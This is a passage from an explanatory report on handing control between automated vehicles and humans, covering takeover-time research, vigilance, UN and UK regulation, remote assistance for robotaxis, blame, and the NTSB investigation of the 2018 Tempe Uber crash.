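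How well someone takes over depends partly on the person. A December 2025 study, *Highly automated driving*, tested participants' mental abilities and then looked at who crashed during a takeover. Working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, was the main determinant of success, ahead of hand-eye coordination and driving experience. A driving test does not measure working memory directly, so a licence is weak evidence that its holder will be good at takeovers.

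### Situation awareness takes longer

Lu and colleagues tried to measure how long people need to understand a traffic scene. They showed 34 young drivers animated clips of a three-lane motorway, lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds, with four or six other cars in view. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and said whether each was faster or slower than their own. Longer clips helped people place the cars, but the benefit levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

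The York list of barriers put the time needed to regain situation awareness at about 20 seconds, a figure that may come from this experiment. If so, it is less precise than it looks. The longest clip lasted 20 seconds, so the experiment shows only that judgements of speed kept improving up to that point. Participants also had nothing else to do and knew they would have to answer questions, so a driver who has just put down a phone might be slower. But the test demanded more than driving does, since a driver doesn't need to know the speed of all six cars to stay in lane. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the time that visually distracted drivers need at about 7 seconds. Twenty seconds is a reasonable planning figure for gaining a full picture of busy traffic, but it isn't a threshold at which awareness returns.

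Two simulator experiments tested whether extra notice helps drivers spot danger. In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel and colleagues had drivers resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, which is a place where danger might emerge, such as where a pedestrian could step out. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. The Dutch road safety institute SWOV ran the other experiment, *Situation awareness increases when drivers have more time*, in which 50 people played a computer game while the car drove and then had either 4 or 6 seconds before they had to take over. Those with 4 seconds looked at 29% of the latent hazards, and those with 6 looked at 47%.

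A driver can respond promptly to a handover signal and still drive badly. The *Literature Review of Handover Issues* from Venturer, a British driverless car project, describes a 2009 experiment in which drivers responded to the signal at once but then braked less effectively than people who had been driving manually. The review attributes this to reduced situation awareness.

Drivers take longer still to regain steady control. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) report on 37 experienced drivers in a motorway simulator at the University of Leeds. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more in another. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then many, and their steering steadied after 35 to 40 seconds. They steered better when the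 handover came on schedule.

The simulated motorway had only gentle curves, and most cars hold their lane for a while if the driver does very little, so a driver who steers imperfectly for forty seconds is not necessarily in danger for all of that time. But such a driver is less able to deal with a second problem, such as a car cutting in just after the handover. Merat and colleagues called for more research on how these drivers cope with sudden events.

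### What simulators miss

Only five of the 129 experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled used real cars. *Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) compared the results of 26 drivers in a simulator with those of 12 in a Tesla on the M40 and M42 motorways in England. In the Tesla, an experimenter in the back seat triggered the takeover requests.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
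| Median takeover time | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Slowest takeover | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

The real risk of a crash probably made drivers quicker on the road. But they also had extra training for insurance reasons, and they switched modes with a stalk beside the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. Eriksson and colleagues concluded that simulators are a valid tool because the two sets of times correlated almost perfectly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they had sorted both sets from fastest to slowest first, and almost any two sets with similarly shaped distributions will correlate strongly once sorted.

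The motorway test also left out much of what makes a takeover hard. The car issued a request to take or give up control every 30 to 45 seconds, so participants had no time to stop thinking about driving. A safety driver sat in the passenger seat, and the participants knew they were responsible throughout. If the owner of a Level 3 car received two unplanned requests a year (an invented figure), a participant in this test would have had six years' worth of practice in 20 minutes.

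Figures from developers' own test fleets have a similar problem. Eriksson and colleagues cite a Google report in which professional test drivers responded to 272 failures in an average of 0.84 seconds. Watching the car was those drivers' job. A private owner will not respond as quickly while answering emails, which is roughly what Level 3 is meant to allow.

Simulator studies probably overestimate how long an alert driver needs to take over and underestimate how often an inattentive driver fails to do so at all. The second error matters more for safety. Participants come to the laboratory rested and sober, and they know that something is going to happen.

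Most experiments also assume that the car detects its own limits in good time, but real cars sometimes don't. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road-vehicle tests in which two production-type systems reached their limits and the cars left their lanes. One system requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before, so a driver who relied on the request would have had about half a second to respond.

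### Vigilance, trust and skill

At Level 2, and in a test car with a safety driver, the person is supposed to watch the road constantly and may get no request to take over. Psychologists call this vigilance, meaning sustained attention to something that rarely happens, and people are poor at it. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, observers watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and their accuracy fell by about 10% within half an hour. A 1974 review by Teichner found that at least half of the eventual decline usually comes in the first 15 minutes.

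The York list gave about 10 minutes as the limit of effective monitoring. This figure may come from an experiment reported in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996). Participants used a flight simulator for 30 minutes, during which the automation failed once. People who had to steer and manage fuel as well as monitor the engines were more likely to catch the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10, as were people doing a simple watching task. But people who only had to monitor the engines did equally well in both periods.

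The experiment compared two ten-minute blocks and found no point at which monitoring stops working. Attention declines gradually, at a rate that depends on the task. The ten-minute figure is a good reason not to expect anyone to supervise a car for an hour, but it doesn't justify a rule that lets drivers monitor for nine minutes and not for eleven. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee and colleagues, 2018) provides more direct evidence for cars. Participants watched for hazards during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving, and their detection got worse as the drive went on.

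Trust makes the decline worse. A driver who watches a car handle 500 journeys without trouble learns that watching is wasted effort, and on those journeys it was. But reliability on ordinary roads is weak evidence that the car can handle an overturned lorry or an odd lane marking. A driver is less likely to stay alert with a system that fails once a year than with one that fails every day. The operator of Uber's test car, for example, was looking away before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

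The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make a person's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate, often because they think people are unreliable. This leaves the operator with the hardest cases, which arise when something has already gone wrong and require more skill than usual. But the machine now does the routine work that used to give the operator practice. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, until the controller reaches its limit and hands over a situation that is nearly out of control. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training.

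Her argument was about industrial plants and aircraft, and only part of it carries over to cars. People who use automation on motorways still drive themselves through towns, so their basic skills may fade slowly. Many handovers will also be routine, such as those before a planned exit. The argument applies best to unplanned handovers, when the software can't interpret something and the driver has a few seconds to understand it and respond. Concern about lost skill goes back decades in aviation, where pilots may fly by hand for only a few minutes of a long flight. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, cite a 1985 warning that cockpit automation could harm pilots' awareness of their systems and their ability to return to manual control.

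### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report in July 2012. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed readings. The captain was on a rest break at the time, and two co-pilots were in charge.

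Within seconds, one of the co-pilots announced that he had the controls and began to fly, an excellent response by the standards of takeover research. But he pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled, meaning the wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings had been wrong for about a minute at most. The BEA found that the crew never recognised the stall, although a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

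The warning could also mislead a pilot who was paying attention to it, because it stopped when the situation got worse. Below a certain measured speed, the computers treated their data as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed reading rose and the warning started again.

Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand or dealing with unreliable airspeed at high altitude. This closely fits Bainbridge's argument, because the autopilot did nearly all the flying at that height and disconnected in the conditions where manual flying was hardest. The BEA recommended regular training in handling stalls manually, including at high altitude.

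The accident shows that extra time is not always enough. Two professional pilots had minutes to work out what was happening, far longer than any driver gets, and their first actions made it harder to understand. One accident can't establish how often such handovers fail, and other crews who lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions kept control.

### Do monitoring, alarms and practice help?

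A car can use cameras to check where its driver is looking. Merat and colleagues tested this in the drive where they switched off the automation for inattention. By the third switch-off, about half the drivers had learned to keep their eyes on the road, so the threat of losing the automation changed their behaviour. But each switch-off gave control to people who had not been looking at the road, and their gaze remained erratic for up to 40 seconds afterwards. Camera monitoring therefore looks more promising for getting the driver's attention while the car is still driving than for deciding when to switch the automation off. It also detects only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else.

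Cameras could also help the car decide how early to issue a request. Liang and colleagues propose that

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer.

They found that a driver's gaze and physical readiness, such as whether the hands are free, are well-tested predictors of takeover time. Signals such as heart rate are less reliable. Across the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets averaged 8.65 seconds, made up of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 312 metres in that time. A car that predicts takeover time might allow 8 seconds for a driver who is watching the road and 12 for one holding a phone. But the prediction will sometimes be wrong, and a driver who needs 25 seconds would run out of time in either case. The method also can't give the driver more time when the car itself gets no warning.

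The type of alarm makes some difference to how quickly drivers respond. Sound and vibration save more than a second because drivers may miss a dashboard light while looking at something else. Alarms that indicate the direction of the hazard do not make drivers faster on average, though they might help them choose the right action. Zhang and colleagues doubt that further work on new kinds of alarm will save much time.

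The evidence for staged warnings, in which the car gives early notice before a more urgent request, is thinner. With the 60-second countdown, drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds to resume control, so they used the extra time. The SWOV experiment suggests that this would help them notice more hazards. Liang and colleagues found that outcomes improve as the time budget grows beyond the driver's takeover time but get worse if it becomes unnecessarily long, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. The right amount of notice also varies with the person. In one study, older participants preferred 45 seconds to 15.

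Practice has one of the largest measured effects, since drivers were a second faster at their second takeover. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers, and banning handheld devices wherever a handover could be urgent. Speed is only part of what a driver needs to learn, though, and most of the evidence comes from repeated takeovers within one experiment. That evidence gives little indication of whether the benefit would last until the next real request, which for a private owner might come months later.

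## How do rules and designs make handover safer, or avoid it?

Rules on handover allow for drivers who respond late or not at all. They require the car to keep driving for a while after it signals the driver to take over, and to stop by itself if nobody does. Designers can instead avoid handover by building a vehicle that never needs its passenger to drive, but it still has to find a safe place to stop and often depends on remote staff.

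### A handover under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a stopping place.

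The driver can switch the system on only when sitting in the driving seat, belted and available to take over. Several things then oblige the car to issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand:

- A planned event, such as the exit on the driver's route. The car must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver ignores it.
- An unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. The car must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
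- A fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.
- A driver who unbuckles, leaves the seat for more than a second, or stops showing signs of being available.

The sequence below shows what happens if the driver does nothing. The distances assume the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking intended under the regulation for this kind of stop.

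| Time since the request | What the car does | Distance covered at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and shuts off any film or game on its own screens | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the warning, with vibration | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill | 524 m |

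The car may slow down during the first ten seconds, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it. After a severe fault, however, it may begin its stop at once. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a closed lane without the driver's help, at any speed the system operates at. The regulation also forbids the system from switching itself off because a collision risk falls outside the cases the regulation specifies. These duties probably protect people more than the ten seconds do, because they address the worst failures in the road tests described earlier, in which cars left their lanes almost without warning.

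The minimum risk manoeuvre should end wherever the risk is lowest in the circumstances. A car that can change lanes may head for the hard shoulder, normally after waiting three seconds so that following traffic sees it slowing. A car that cannot change lanes stops in its own lane. The system then switches off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car will not move again without manual input. The driver cannot use the automation again until they next start the car.

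**Taking control back.** A driver should not take control of the car by accident, for example by brushing the wheel with a knee. During a request to take over, the system switches off if the driver steers firmly, or brakes or accelerates with a hand on the wheel. It also switches off if the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that they are attentive. It is not allowed to switch automatically to a driver assistance mode that keeps steering, which could leave the driver unsure which tasks were theirs.

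To count as attentive under the regulation, a driver only has to look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors, or turn their head towards the driving task. They can do that well before they know where the surrounding cars are. The regulation therefore requires checks on the driver's hands and eyes, but leaves situation awareness largely to the driver. Shutting off the car's own screens also doesn't stop the driver from using a handheld phone.

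The check on availability is looser still. The car must detect two separate signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request. If a driver passed out just after giving both signs, a car that took the full time allowed for each step and then waited the minimum ten seconds after the request would begin to stop after 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds. At 130 km/h, it would have travelled about 2 kilometres. The car would be driving itself during that time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if something goes wrong that the car cannot handle.

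Ten seconds will be too short for some drivers, so the manoeuvre will not be rare in a large fleet. If 500,000 cars each made two handover requests a year and 2% of drivers missed the deadline (invented figures), there would be 20,000 automatic stops a year on fast roads. The arrangement's safety would then depend heavily on how many of those stops ended in a live lane.

### Regulation 185 and the gaps in it

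The new UN regulation on automated driving, adopted by vote in June 2026 but not yet in force, covers more than motorway lane keeping. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the framework separates automated features that need a "fallback user" to resume control on request (ADSF-1) from those that don't (ADSF-2). A car with an ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before it transfers control. If nobody is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the framework's version of a minimal risk condition.

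In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the engineers' association SAE objected to wording in the official guidance that held cars without a fallback user to a lower standard when they stop than cars with one. SAE's revision would require either kind of car, on leaving its operating limits, to aim for a safe place where traffic rules allow it to stop. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the rules require safeguards, such as disabling the manual controls while the system is driving, against foreseeable misuse.

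Less than four months after the vote, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, asked for a long list of changes to the handover provisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their papers for a UN meeting in October 2026 say that the text does not clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. They also warn that a reader could take it to mean the car must begin handing over whenever the user asks, even if the user is in no state to drive. Their main proposals are these:

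- The car warns the user through more than one sense, and strengthens the warning if the user is slow to re-engage.
- It suspends films and similar activities on its own screens when the handover starts.
- It gives up control gradually as the user takes it, and can increase its control again if the vehicle responds unsafely.
- It counts the user as ready only if they can physically reach the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover.
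- It stops by itself if the time runs out, or if there was never enough time for a safe handover.

Regulation 157 already contains versions of the first two, so the five proposers evidently think the broader regulation is less explicit than the older one on important points. The gradual transfer is new and would help while the driver's steering settles. However, the driver and the machine would both have some control during the transfer, which could make it harder to tell which of them caused a swerve.

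The regulation also has a gap on where vehicles stop. SAE pointed out, in another proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. The regulation does not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a manufacturer might not have to report a car that stopped successfully in the fast lane under this heading. In July, the experts drafting the guidance postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision. A new working group, which holds its first meeting in The Hague from 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

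According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, published on 30 July, requires a Level 3 car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if its user fails to take over. The car must be able to change lanes as part of the manoeuvre. The standard will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

### Britain's user-in-charge

The UN rules govern the car, while Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets out the legal position of the person inside it. When an authorised feature that may need a person is driving, the Act calls whoever sits within reach of the controls the user-in-charge. That person can't be prosecuted for offences arising from the way the car drives itself. If it runs a red light or hits a cyclist, the authorities deal with the company that obtained the authorisation. The user-in-charge still has a driver's other duties, such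 as having insurance, holding a licence and being sober.

The car ends this arrangement by issuing a transition demand, which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take control. The immunity lasts until that period expires, whether or not they have responded. If a car allows ten seconds and breaks the speed limit after six, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. If they are asleep and the car is standing in a live lane after twenty seconds, they are responsible as a driver would be.

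Much therefore depends on the length of the period and the quality of the warning. The draft safety principles leave both to other rules, and the Department for Transport said in June 2026 that it would consult on the details of authorisation later. Its earlier call for evidence on the wider framework set out what it called emerging thinking but did not settle the rules. Vehicles will also go through type approval against Regulation 185, which covers interactions with users, so the gaps that Canada and the others identified could also affect Britain.

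### Few cars let the driver look away

The market for Level 3 cars has shrunk while the rules for them have expanded. The table summarises what companies and the press had reported by early 2026.

| Maker | What it offered or planned | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Honda | Traffic-jam system on 100 Legend saloons in Japan | Leased from 2021, never a mass-market product |
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, up to 95 km/h in Germany | Left out of the revised S-Class in 2026 |
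| BMW | Personal Pilot on the 7 Series, up to 60 km/h | Reportedly left out of the revised model in 2026 |
| Stellantis | STLA AutoDrive, up to 60 km/h | Shelved before launch |
| Changan and BAIC | One model each in China, up to 50 and 80 km/h | First Chinese permits in December 2025, for named roads |
| General Motors | Eyes-off motorway driving on the Cadillac Escalade IQ | Announced for 2028 |
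| Ford | Eyes-off driving on a cheaper electric platform | Announced for 2028 |

Press reports gave much the same reasons for the three retreats, which were high cost and weak demand. Buyers paid thousands of euros for early systems that let them read at the wheel, but only on certain motorways, in good weather and often only in slow traffic, which helps explain the weak demand. Manufacturers had to fit extra sensors and backup steering and brakes so that the car could keep driving until the driver took over.

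A Level 2 system avoids most of that expense because the driver is the backup. It can also work in more places, including cities. Under the EUR-Lex text of UN Regulation 171, which governs these systems, the system assists the driver but never replaces them, so the driver remains responsible for control. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* objects that hands-off versions turn drivers into passive supervisors, a job people do badly, while leaving them "100% legally responsible". If manufacturers replace Level 3 systems with Level 2 systems, they avoid the formal takeover request but bring back the problem of keeping drivers vigilant.

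Safe handover may still be possible despite the commercial retreat, since a record of crashes was not among the reported reasons for it. The announced American systems could succeed if they work at full motorway speed, but they would still face the problem Bainbridge described, that operators rarely get to practise.

### Cars that never ask the passenger

A Level 4 vehicle doesn't need a passenger to take over, because it stops by itself if it can't continue. It may have no steering wheel. A European Commission regulation has set EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the duty to monitor a driver's availability does not apply to them. Eliminating the handover improves safety wherever stopping is safe, because a sleeping passenger is then not a hazard.

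But a car that stops in every uncertain situation will block roads. Operators therefore employ remote assistants, who advise the car when it requests help. As Waymo describes the process, a car facing an odd arrangement of traffic cones might send camera images and a question to a human agent. Until the agent responds, the car keeps driving if it can, and otherwise waits. The agent may answer the question or suggest a path, but does not steer or brake. The software then decides whether to use the advice.

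This differs from remote driving, in which a person elsewhere controls the vehicle over a data link. A UK paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, separates four kinds of remote support:

| Kind | What the remote person does |
|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until someone lifts the order |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles without driving them |
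| Remote assistance | Provides information while the system keeps driving |
| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle |

Delay is a serious danger in remote driving and a smaller one in remote assistance. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that signals took about 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. At 50 km/h a car travels about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would matter a great deal to a remote driver braking for a child. A remote assistant looking at a stationary car can take ten seconds to understand the scene, and the delay usually just holds up traffic.

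A remote assistant's advice can still be wrong. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings, a Waymo in Austin sent a remote assistant a query in January 2026 about whether a vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car passed the bus. The software had identified the right question, but the person made an error in a judgement that people are supposed to be good at. An assistant sees a few camera views of a street they were not watching a moment earlier, so this handover has its own situation awareness problem.

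### When many cars ask at once

In the same letter, Waymo put its remote assistance staff at about 70 on duty at any time, for roughly 3,000 cars, or one person for every 43. Cruise had said in 2023 that it used about one for every 15 to 20. Whether a ratio is adequate depends on how often the cars ask and how long each answer takes:

staff busy at once = cars × requests per car per hour × minutes per request / 60.

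If 3,000 cars each requested help once an hour and each answer took half a minute (invented figures), about 25 people would be busy on average. A team of 70 would be more than enough as long as the requests were spread out. But if 1,000 cars requested help in the same minute, the team would need about seven minutes to answer them all.

Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant before crossing. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Videos showed several cars stopped at junctions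 with hazard lights on, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

The cars could still cross a dark junction. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step as a precaution in its early deployment, when only a few cars requested confirmation at a time. During the power cut, this precaution became a weakness across the fleet, because the same event caused thousands of requests and made every stationary car more of a nuisance. More staff would have helped, but an operator can't sensibly employ enough people for the worst hour of the year. Waymo said it would instead send information about a power cut to the whole fleet, so that cars could cross more decisively and request confirmation less often. This reduces the queue by accepting a little more residual risk at each junction, a decision that passengers don't see.

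Before deployment, a regulator could require operators to cut off or delay all remote help to a simulated fleet and see where the cars stop. The UK paper suggests possible new requirements for how a system performs when expected remote support does not arrive.

Few binding rules yet cover remote staff. A California law in effect since 1 July 2026 requires operators of driverless cars to give emergency services a dedicated phone line, and to fit a device that lets firefighters or police at the scene speak to a remote human operator. When officials electronically close an area, the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. At federal level, NHTSA has listed remote assistance as a possible chapter in its revised voluntary guidance and is taking comments until July 2027. Consumer Reports (2026) wants any federal reporting system to record whether remote assistance was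 in use during an incident. None of these measures sets a minimum number of staff or a maximum waiting time.

### Remote captains

The same questions arise with ships, but more slowly. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. It planned a voluntary code for May 2026 and a mandatory one to take effect in January 2032. The code allows a crew to run a ship from a remote operations centre on land.

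The organisation's working group agreed early on that every such ship must have a human master, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board, but must be able to intervene when necessary. Only one remote centre may be responsible for a ship at a time. This makes it clear who is in control during a handover, which was the York researchers' concern. A Waymo assistant, by contrast, has no comparable command over the car.

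Time is the main practical difference. In open water an officer may have many minutes to study a developing problem, so a remote master could reach full situation awareness before acting. In a narrow channel there is less time, and a large ship cannot pull over. A vessel that stops its engines keeps moving and may drift towards the shore, so its minimal risk condition depends on depth, wind and traffic. As with the insulin pump, no single definition of that condition covers every situation.

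The master's continuing responsibility also has a drawback, because a person on land may be held legally responsible for a ship whose software acted in a way they could not predict or correct in time.

### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem a "moral crumple zone" (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system often takes the blame for a failure, even when the operator had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

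Her examples include Air France 447 and the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. There, a valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. Early accounts stressed operator error despite the misleading display.

Elish's argument that operators become scapegoats is harder to assess when the operator really was careless. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber over the death in Tempe. The safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But Uber had designed a job that required hours of vigilance from one person sitting alone, and psychologists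 had known for decades that people's attention tends to lapse in such work. Elish's argument still holds in a weaker form, because even a justified finding against the operator can distract from the people who made the operator's failure likely.

Britain's immunity answers much of this criticism. It stops prosecutors from treating a person as the driver when the law allows that person to look away. Before the Act, someone in a Level 3 car could have been prosecuted for a manoeuvre they didn't choose and weren't watching.

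The protection is weakest just after the transition period ends, which is when Elish's argument applies most strongly. The time limit is fixed, and some alert, willing people will need longer. One remedy would be a defence for a user-in-charge who responded as quickly as a careful and competent driver could have. Courts would then have to decide what such a driver could have understood in the time, using evidence from experiments whose results vary widely between people. A fixed limit is easier to apply and gives drivers a reason to stay awake. It is probably fairer to keep the limit but set it from the slow end of the measured response times, and to make the car's own stop safe enough that missing the limit rarely hurts anyone.

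The immunity also excludes many of the people most exposed to blame. It does not cover a driver supervising a Level 2 car, however much of the driving the car does. It does not cover a remote assistant either, because a user-in-charge has to be inside the vehicle. If an assistant responsible for 43 cars gives a wrong answer during a power cut, the operator can blame human error, and the decision to employ only 70 people may get less attention.

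## What evidence do investigators need after an incident?

To find out why an autonomous system harmed someone, investigators need to know what it detected, how it interpreted that, which rules it followed, and what the people responsible for it were doing. The most detailed public example is the investigation of the crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to report. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash to the tenth of a second.

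### Tempe, second by second

The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The table shows how the software interpreted Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road from the car's left to its right.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took her to be | Where it expected her to go |
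|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
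| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Along the car's lane |

The radar detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but whenever the software changed its label for an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore kept registering her as a new object that was either stationary or travelling along the road. The software planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

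By 1.2 seconds before impact, that plan no longer worked, and the software detected an emergency. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, because it worried the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to intervene, but no alarm told the operator that it had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact and planned a gentle slowdown. Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it while driving the car.

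The operator had looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before, so the alarm did not draw her eyes back to the road. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

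### How investigators knew

Video alone would have misled investigators about how visible Herzberg was. In the forward-facing camera footage, she appears only about 2 seconds before impact, which makes the collision look nearly unavoidable. Four nights after the crash, police placed an officer of similar height, in dark clothes and with a bicycle, at points along her route. A second officer, driving the same car at 5 mph, could see the first from 637 feet before the impact site, a distance the car would cover in nearly ten seconds at 45 mph. The second officer was driving slowly and knew what to look for, so the test probably overstates how early an ordinary driver would have noticed her. But it showed that the street was much better lit than the footage suggested.

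The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed information from the driving system, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes. Police obtained records from streaming companies showing that her account had played a television show throughout the trip. Neither record proves that she was watching, but the camera facing her showed that she had looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes.

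Most of the data came from Uber, whose conduct was under investigation. Investigators checked Uber's figures for the car's motion against data from Volvo's original control modules, which had separately stored between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact. They could not check the software's labels and predictions in this way.

Investigators relied on interviews, policies and personnel records for their findings about the company. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had reviewed video and caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. In autumn 2017, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars.

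Other crashes need evidence that Tempe did not. The table combines the two.

| Evidence | What it can settle |
|---|---|
| Sensor records | Whether the system could have detected the hazard. At Tempe it did, 5.6 seconds ahead |
| The system's interpretation | What it took the hazard to be, and what it expected to happen |
| Software version and design rules | Why it responded as it did, and which other vehicles share the fault. Uber's other Volvos ran the same software |
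| Control status | Whether the person or the machine was driving, and when that changed |
| Operator behaviour | Where the person was looking and what they did |
| Remote-assistance logs | What a remote worker saw, was asked and answered, as in the wrong answer about an Austin school bus |
| Data from bystander systems | What happened outside the vehicle's own view, or before it began recording |
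| Company records | Who knew about a risk, and what they did about it |

### What the UN recorder stores

A robotaxi may have nobody on board to interview. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice that standardises data for crash investigators, says that the driving system "could be the only witness" to a collision.

The event data recorder in an ordinary car is a poor substitute for a recorder designed for automated vehicles. It typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so hitting a pedestrian or cyclist may leave no record, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025). The airbags did not deploy in the Tempe crash. Chen and Hynd work for TRL, a British transport research company that advised the UK government on what a recorder for automated vehicles should contain. The UN calls this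 recorder a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), and Regulation 185 will require one if it enters into force.

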